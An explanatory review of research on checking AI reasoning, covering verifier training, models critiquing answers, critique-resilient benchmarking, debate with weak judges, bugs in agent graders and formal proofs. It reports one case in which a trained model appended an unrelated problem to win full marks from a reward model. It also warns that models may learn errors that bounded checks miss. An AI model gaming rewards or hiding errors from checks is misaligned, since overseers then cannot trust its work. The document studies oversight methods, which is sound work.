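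Kong and colleagues also used these grades to train a verifier. On 94 held-out proofs, a version rewarded only for its verdicts rejected 67.3% of the invalid proofs, while a version also rewarded for its reasons rejected 72.1%. The two versions accepted valid proofs at nearly the same rate. Better reasons therefore seem to have led to better verdicts, an effect DeepSeek hadn't observed. However, the difference is fewer than five proofs, and the reward depended on detailed expert annotations, which DeepSeek wanted to avoid.

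### Training on a model's critiques of its own checks

Rahman and colleagues tried to use neither expert annotations nor answer keys. They had one model write solutions to 8,000 mathematics problems and another, Qwen3-32B, check each step. In one version, Qwen then criticised its own check for missed mistakes, correct steps marked as wrong and faulty reasoning, and used the criticism to revise it. In other versions, it checked each solution 16 times and took a majority vote.

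The team trained smaller models on each set of checks and tested them on 3,400 solutions in which people had marked the first wrong step. The scores combine accuracy on correct and incorrect solutions, with 100 as the maximum:

| How Qwen produced the training data | Model that gives only verdicts | Model that also writes reasons |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 63.9 | 59.8 |
| One check, criticised and revised | 65.8 | 62.1 |
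| Vote of 16 checks on the whole solution | 66.6 | 65.0 |
| The same vote, then criticism and revision | 66.9 | 63.7 |
| Vote of 16 checks on each step | 67.5 | 65.7 |
| One check with the correct answer supplied | 66.4 | 63.2 |

Criticising a single check helped, but voting helped more. This comparison is biased towards voting, which used 16 responses per solution, while the critique version used three. Adding a critique after a vote is a more informative test, because the vote had already used the larger amount of computation. The added critique raised one model's score by 0.3 points and lowered the other's by 1.3, so it contributed little beyond what the vote provided.

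Having the correct answer helped Qwen less than one might expect, because an answer key can verify the final answer but not each step. Rahman and colleagues explain that having the answer led Qwen to approve faulty steps in solutions with the right answer and reject sound steps in solutions with the wrong one.

The researchers also labelled 788 steps by hand without seeing Qwen's labels. The step-by-step vote matched their labels 89% of the time, and a single check matched them 76% of the time. They report no such figure for the revised checks, so the effect of the critiques on the labels is known only indirectly, through the models trained on those labels.

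In a further experiment, the team used models trained on the step-by-step votes to reward another model for solving problems. At first, that model learned to append an unrelated problem it could already solve. The reward model graded the appended problem and gave full marks, while accuracy on the real problems fell almost to zero. The team prevented this by requiring each response to contain exactly one answer and nothing after it, which a simple program can check. With this rule, training with the best reward model produced an average accuracy of 47.4% on six mathematics tests, compared with 43.9% for training with an answer key.

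## Critiques that carry checkable evidence

DeepSeek's experts taught a model to tell real flaws from invented ones, but nobody has shown how well it does this on proofs the experts never saw. Another approach is to accept a critique only if it comes with a witness that can be checked, such as the marks 0 and 10 for the averaging program. If every critique had to include one, a single check might end the regress.

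Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) use this idea to rank language models in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*. They expect that people will soon be unable to write problems hard enough for the best models or to confirm the answers, so their method has no answer key. Models set each other mathematical problems and criticise each other's answers, and people decide only the disputes that other models can't settle. An answer counts as correct if no critic has proved it wrong, a standard the researchers call *critique-resilient* correctness.

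### What a witness has to show

Marro and colleagues define a witness as something that certifies an error and that a judge can verify by looking at only a small part of the answer. A witness might be a failing test, a contradiction, or a counterexample to one step of a proof.

*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives a good example. A model had written a proof about a rectangle divided into smaller rectangles, no three of which share a corner. It claimed that every cut must run all the way across, so that the pieces form parallel strips. A square cut in half horizontally, with only the lower half then cut vertically, is a counterexample. No three pieces share a corner, but the vertical cut stops in the middle of the square. Anyone can draw this without following the rest of the proof. The judge then has to see that the error is fatal because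 the later steps rely on the strips.

Experts had originally labelled this proof valid. Nie and colleagues re-examined the 42 solutions with that label in a published test and relabelled five as invalid. A human expert confirmed the changes.

In the scheme of Marro and colleagues, a judge has a fixed budget of effort for checking each witness. This *bounded check* has three possible verdicts:

- *Upheld*: the witness shows the alleged error.
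- *Rejected*: it doesn't.
- *Unresolved*: the judge can't tell within the budget.

The researchers require the check to be *sound*, meaning the judge never upholds an invalid witness, but they don't require critics to find a witness for every error.

### A dispute from start to finish

The models take turns as authors and answerers:

1. An author writes a problem and its own answer. Every other model may criticise both, and one upheld critique removes the problem.
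2. Another model answers the problem. The author accepts the answer or criticises it.
3. The two models can debate the critique for up to five turns each.
4. The six models not involved in the dispute judge the critique. If they all reach the same verdict, it stands.
5. Otherwise, a person decides.

One published dispute concerned a type of mathematical operator that has a list of numbers called eigenvalues. The size of such an operator can be measured in several ways. The *trace norm* adds the absolute values of the eigenvalues, while the *Hilbert–Schmidt norm* squares them, adds the squares and takes the square root. For the eigenvalues 3 and 4, the trace norm is 7 and the Hilbert–Schmidt norm is 5. The answer gave the formula for the Hilbert–Schmidt norm but called it the trace norm.

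The critic accepted the first two parts of the answer but objected to this confusion in the third, and to a claim that isn't true in general. The answerer conceded both points. Five of the six judges upheld the critique. GPT-3.5 rejected it for a strange reason: the answerer had won by admitting its mistakes. Because of this dissent, the dispute went to a human adjudicator.

She can confirm the mistake by comparing the formula with the two definitions, without checking the proofs in the other parts. But she also has to decide how much it matters. Her main options are:

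| What the adjudicator finds | Verdict | Who wins |
|---|---|---|
| The alleged flaw is real and substantial | Upheld | Critic |
| Some of the alleged flaws are real and others are not | Upheld | Critic |
| The alleged flaw isn't real | Rejected | Answerer |
| The alleged flaw is real but very minor | Rejected | Answerer |
| The answer has a flaw, but not the alleged one | Rejected | Answerer |
| She can't tell | Unresolved | Nobody |

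A model can therefore win with an answer the adjudicator knows is wrong if the critic blamed the wrong step. The witness makes it easier to confirm that a flaw exists, but the adjudicator must still judge whether the flaw is substantial or minor.

### How often people had to decide

The eight models ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each tried to write one problem in each of 44 areas of mathematics. The four strongest models succeeded in every area, while GPT-3.5 produced a usable problem in only eight, even with five attempts at each.

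This left 1,897 pairings of a problem with an answering model. The answerer gave up in 78, and the author accepted the answer in 1,201 and disputed it in 618. The panels unanimously upheld 566 critiques, unanimously rejected ten, and passed 44 to people, about 7% of the disputes. (These counts add up to 620, two more than the 618 disputes.) The final results imply that people upheld about 27 of the 44, or 61%, while the unanimous panels upheld 98% of the critiques they decided.

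The adjudicators had master's degrees or doctorates in mathematics or computer science. They could use any tool, including language models, and could skip problems outside their competence. Labelling took about 90 hours. People judged 186 claims, including those from preliminary experiments, so each claim took about half an hour if the 90 hours cover all of them. Judging a claim is much less work than writing or fully checking an answer to a frontier problem, but it still requires an expert.

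Marro and colleagues don't report how often the adjudicators agreed with each other. A second person reviewed verdicts given with low confidence, and a third settled any disagreement. The researchers also tested whether models could replace people as final adjudicators. At worst, the ranking changed by the equivalent of two neighbouring models swapping places. But people had decided only about 2% of the outcomes, so if models replaced them only in those cases, the ranking could hardly have changed, however poor the models' judgement.

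The rankings were stable in other respects. Scores calculated from some of the problems predicted 92% of the results on the rest, compared with 65% for always predicting that the answerer would win. The rankings also largely matched those from three mathematics competitions, with rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.85. But four of the models scored above 80% in those competitions and the other four below 30%, so almost any reasonable test would separate the two groups. The results are weaker evidence that the method can rank the best models against each other, which is its purpose.

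### What survival means

If the check is sound, an upheld witness proves that the answer is wrong. An answer without an upheld critique may be correct, or it may contain an error that the critics missed. Survival therefore means less when most answers are wrong. Suppose that critics find a valid witness for 80% of wrong answers:

| Out of 100 answers | 30 are wrong | 90 are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 24 | 72 |
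| Wrong answers that survive | 6 | 18 |
| Correct answers that survive | 70 | 10 |
| Share of surviving answers that are wrong | 8% | 64% |

The critics are equally good in both columns, and every rejection is justified. But when the problems are so hard that 90% of the answers are wrong, which is when people most need the method, most of the answers that the critics don't reject are wrong too.

In the experiment, only the model that wrote a problem critiqued the answers to it, so an answer to one of GPT-3.5's problems passed if GPT-3.5 found no fault in it. To estimate how many wrong answers passed, Marro and colleagues had GPT-5.4 check pairs of passing answers to the same problem for contradictions, since at least one answer in a contradictory pair must be wrong. It found contradictions in 160 of 3,779 pairs, or 4%. GPT-3.5's answers contradicted Claude's in nine of 62 pairs, while answers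 by the four strongest models almost never contradicted each other.

This method can't detect a mistake that both models make, or a faulty proof of a correct conclusion, so the real number of missed errors could be much higher. Marro and colleagues point out that stronger critics can later test the same answers. An answer counted as correct can then be reclassified as incorrect, but no number of failed critiques can prove it correct.

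### Is the check sound?

The guarantee about upheld critiques depends on soundness, which the experiment assumes but doesn't fully enforce. A critique consists of a verdict and free-text notes, with no separate place for a witness. A critic can therefore submit a persuasive general argument, which the judges may assess instead of evidence.

The instructions also tell the judges that a concession by the answerer confirms the critique. This is sensible when the answerer recognises a real mistake, as in the dispute about norms. But a model that gives in too easily might concede when it was right, and judges following the instructions would then uphold an invalid critique.

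All six judges could also share a misconception. People don't see a dispute if the panel is unanimous, so they wouldn't catch the mistake. Having people review a random sample of the 566 upheld critiques would show how often this happens.

Even a small rate of false witnesses can matter. Suppose 30 of the 100 answers in the table are wrong, and judges also uphold an invalid critique of 5% of the correct answers. Then 13% of the rejected answers would be correct.

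Marro and colleagues offer some evidence that critics are reliable, again using GPT-5.4 as the standard. GPT-5.4 agreed with 88% to 96% of the verdicts that models gave as critics. It agreed with 95% of GPT-3.5's verdicts, although only 16% of GPT-3.5's own answers were correct. The researchers conclude that catching errors is much easier than avoiding them. But the F1 scores published with these figures imply that almost all the agreement was on one of the two possible verdicts, so the figures can't show that a weak critic is good at both finding errors and approving correct answers.

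### Answers too obscure to check

If critics could win only by proving an error, a model could protect itself by writing vaguely. The rules therefore let a critic claim *obscurity*, meaning that a judge can't verify the answer within the budget. The critic might point to a major claim with no justification, an undefined symbol, or a computation that would take too long to check. If the judges uphold the claim, the critic wins as if it had proved an error.

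Allowing claims of obscurity lets the critic win against a long argument whose false step nobody can find. But it also penalises a correct proof that is too long or too terse for the judge, so an upheld claim doesn't show that the answer is wrong. The judge may just lack the knowledge to fill a gap that a specialist would fill without noticing.

A gap can also be hard to confirm, because the missing justification may be elsewhere in the answer. If the answerer supplies the missing step during the debate, this counts under the instructions as confirming that the critic was right. That is reasonable if the goal is to reward complete answers, but a user who wants to know whether the conclusion is true would need separate verdicts for "wrong" and "impossible to check".

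### Quotations from a text the judge can't read

Earlier experiments on debate used quotations, a simpler kind of evidence. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), two models argued for different answers to a question about a story. The judge couldn't read the story, but the debaters could quote from it, and a program marked a quotation as verified if the same words occurred in the text. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. Language-model judges improved from 48% to 76%.

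A program that checks quotations against a story confirms only that the words appear there. Suppose the question is whether Marta stole a ring, and a debater quotes her saying, "I never touched the ring." She says this to the police but confesses two pages later, and a judge who can't read the story doesn't know that. Debate has an advantage over a single adviser here because the opponent can quote the confession, but only if the opponent finds it. Quotations also can't show that something is missing from the story.

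Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on more kinds of questions in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*. When only the debaters could read the text, judges did better with debate than when they answered alone. When judges had the same information as the debaters, the results were mixed. Much of the benefit in the reading experiments may therefore have come from showing judges selected parts of a text they couldn't otherwise see. Without such a text, as in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a judge may have to work out the answer to judge a critique.

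Words can also misrepresent what happened. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which an AI agent must verify a bank customer's identity. The researchers took a correct run and removed the step that recorded the verification in the bank's database, but left the conversation unchanged. One automatic grader accepted the altered run because the customer had stated her date of birth in the conversation. Another looked for the record in the database and correctly rejected the run.

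### Running the counterexample

Automatic graders have served as stopping points in several of the experiments so far, but they are programs and can have bugs. Zhang and colleagues looked for bugs in the graders of published tests for AI agents. The witness for such a bug is a wrong solution that the grader accepts or a correct one that it rejects, and anyone can run the grader to check its response.

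A model read about 43,000 lines of code from 82 graders in a test called Agents' Last Exam and reported 723 possible defects. After a second model tried to refute each report, 158 remained. Most of the rejected reports exaggerated the severity of a problem or objected to an intentional design choice, while few misread the code or invented numbers.

The researchers then ran counterexamples for 70 of the remaining reports:

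| Result of the run | Reports |
|---|---|
| The grader made the predicted mistake | 36 |
| The grader didn't make the mistake | 2 |
| The counterexample failed to run | 1 |
| Inconclusive, because the reference solution didn't get full marks either | 31 |

The confirmed reports concern 27 of the 82 graders. One grader compared only totals, so it gave full marks to a program that assigned every transaction to an "unknown customer". Another accepted a medical analysis that used random numbers in place of the patients' survival times. Both graders had omitted a necessary check, and the researchers could show each omission with a wrong solution that the grader accepted.

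The inconclusive cases show that running a program doesn't always settle a dispute. If even the reference solution fails, the problem may be in the researchers' setup. Of the 38 reports left after excluding these cases and the failed run, 36 proved correct, but this is weak evidence about the 88 reports that the researchers didn't test this way.

A person may also have to decide whether the counterexample is wrong. For another test, Terminal-Bench, the researchers made 133 altered versions of the reference solutions, for example by cutting off the end of a script or changing a number. The official graders accepted 44 of them. Of those, ten were wrong and 34 still met every requirement, some because the missing part had no effect. The runs proved that the graders accepted the altered solutions, but people had to compare some of them with the task to decide whether the graders had made a mistake.

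It is also easier to show that a grader is wrong than that it is right. Zhang and colleagues write that a grader that passes their checks has separated the solutions they built, not every solution an agent could produce. Models also can't yet reliably write better graders. Those the researchers' own system wrote for Terminal-Bench accepted only 45% of the reference solutions, counting missing verdicts as rejections.

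### What a proof checker leaves open

A formal proof goes further than a witness because it can establish that a conclusion is correct. The author writes the statement and every step in a language such as Lean, and a program checks that each step follows from the rules. Nobody has to search for a faulty step, so a longer proof doesn't need more human judgement.

But the checker can't tell whether the formal statement expresses what the author meant. Take Goldbach's conjecture, a famously difficult problem, which says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Someone might formalise it like this:

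> For every even number *n* greater than 2, there are whole numbers *p* and *q* such that, if *p* and *q* are both prime, then *p* + *q* = *n*.

This statement looks right, but it has a trivial proof. If *p* and *q* are both 4, they aren't prime, so the "if" condition fails, and an "if A, then B" statement is true whenever A is false. A checker would accept this proof for every *n*. The correct version requires that *p* and *q* are both prime *and* add up to *n*. A critic can point out the difference in one sentence, but someone who understands the conjecture has to confirm it.

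Marro and colleagues list this as one of three limits of formal verification. Another is that many tasks are hard or impossible to formalise. The third is that if a model's formal proof is too long for people to read, they have to trust the model they wanted to test. This is less convincing, because people need to trust only the checker, which doesn't depend on who wrote the proof, and their own reading of the statement and its definitions. That reading can be demanding in advanced mathematics, but it doesn't grow with the length of the proof.

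In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with Lean proofs. OpenAI said the results without formal proofs could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. A mathematician checking a formalised result can concentrate on whether the formal statement matches the paper's claim, but someone still has to check the arguments for the other results.

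Nie and colleagues used their own system of AI critics to review 11 OpenAI preprints, which they don't link to that release. The system reported nontrivial mistakes in all 11, and human experts confirmed them. The corrections didn't change the main conclusions.

### Leaving experts fewer solutions to review

The system, OSVerify, is meant for a situation in which models produce many solutions to a hard problem, few are correct, and experts don't have time to read them all. It works as follows:

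1. A critic reads the whole solution and then smaller and smaller parts of it, listing possible errors.
2. A validator receives the problem, the full solution and one alleged error. It decides whether the error is substantial, minor or not real, and repeats this judgement 16 times.
3. The system rejects the solution if the share of "substantial" verdicts for any one error reaches a chosen threshold.
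4. Experts review the solutions that remain.

In the method of Marro and colleagues, people judge disputed critiques and don't examine the answers that survive. In Nie and colleagues' system, experts review the surviving solutions but never see the rejected ones, so a rare correct proof is lost if the validator wrongly confirms an invented flaw in it. Nie and colleagues therefore limit the share of valid solutions that the system may reject, and then try to reject as many invalid ones as possible. They call this *one-sided verification*.

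The work left for experts is easy to calculate. If *p* is the share of valid solutions, *r* the share of invalid solutions that the system rejects, and *f* the share of valid solutions that it rejects, then

reviews per valid solution kept = 1 + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*) / (*p*(1 − *f*)).

Nie and colleagues compared OSVerify with a vote of 16 judgements on the whole solution. Both used gpt-oss-120b, a model chosen to be weak relative to the problems. With at most 5% of the valid solutions rejected, the systems rejected these shares of the invalid ones:

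| Test | Vote on the whole solution | OSVerify | OSVerify with a specially trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam competition | 38% | 70% | 90% |
| Other competition problems | 69% | 85% | 83% |
| Research problems | 36% | 58% | 62% |

Suppose one research solution in 20 is valid and each method rejects exactly 5% of the valid ones. Experts would then review about 14 solutions for each valid one they find after the vote, nine after OSVerify, and between eight and nine after OSVerify with the trained validator. OSVerify reduces how many solutions experts have to read, but each review is as difficult as before.

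OSVerify also did better than the vote when both used the same amount of computation. This supports the idea that an alleged error is easier to judge than a whole solution. On the research problems, the model rated a randomly chosen bad item worse than a good one 68% of the time for whole solutions and 90% of the time for alleged errors. But the reference labels behind these figures aren't equally reliable, because people labelled the solutions and another model, GPT-6 Astra, labelled the alleged errors.

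The Putnam results may also be too favourable. All the valid solutions in that test were official ones, and all the invalid ones came from models. The trained validator had learned partly from other official Putnam solutions, so it may have recognised their style. Training helped much less on the research problems and not at all on the other competition problems.

The 5% limit in these results isn't a guarantee, because the researchers chose the thresholds on the same solutions they tested on. With only 35 valid research solutions, a 5% limit means the system rejected at most one of them. In a separate test, they set the threshold on 100 other valid Putnam solutions, using a statistical rule that should keep false rejections below 5% with 90% confidence. OSVerify then rejected two of 50 valid solutions and 45 of 58 invalid ones. Under the same rule, the vote rejected none of either kind.

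This rule offers a guarantee only if new solutions resemble the ones used to set the threshold. A correct proof by a model may look quite different from an official competition solution. For an open research problem, nobody has a hundred known valid solutions for setting a new threshold.

### Flaws with no short witness

A witness must let the judge confirm a flaw from a small part of the output. Omissions often fail this condition. Nie and colleagues had to make an exception for them by letting the critic give "whole solution" as the error's location when a solution doesn't do everything the problem asks. One of the five proofs they relabelled lacked half of the required argument, which takes up more than a page in the official solution. The judge must read the whole proof to confirm this, as with the complaint about typing errors.

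Running a program can turn an omission into a visible failure, as with the grader that ignored the customers, but written advice can't be run. Suppose a city asks a model which of two libraries to close, and the model overlooks a housing estate planned next to one of them. A critic can produce the building permit, but that proves only that the estate is coming. Someone still has to consider the estate alongside the other reasons to decide whether it would change the recommendation.

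Poor judgement is harder to demonstrate. The model might report every cost and visitor number correctly but give too much weight to a single bad year. The critic then has no false sentence to point to. An experienced librarian may see that the conclusion is unwise, but her reasons come from having watched many libraries recover from bad years. The city could test the recommendation by closing the library and waiting, but nobody can run that test in advance.

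People may also agree on the facts and the likely consequences but disagree about what the city owes to whom. One resident may put the lowest cost per visitor first, while another cares most about children who have no quiet place to study at home. A critic can show that the report favours one of these aims without saying so. The residents or their representatives must decide whether that aim is the wrong one, and no counterexample can settle it.

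Marro and colleagues say their method suits some fields better than others and leave open whether it can work for ethics, creative writing or policy analysis. They also warn that models might learn to make errors that a bounded check can't catch, which would give people false confidence in the answers. The report on the libraries would pass such a check if all its figures were right. A model trained only on the results of such checks would learn to get the figures right, but its reward would be the same whichever library it recommended.
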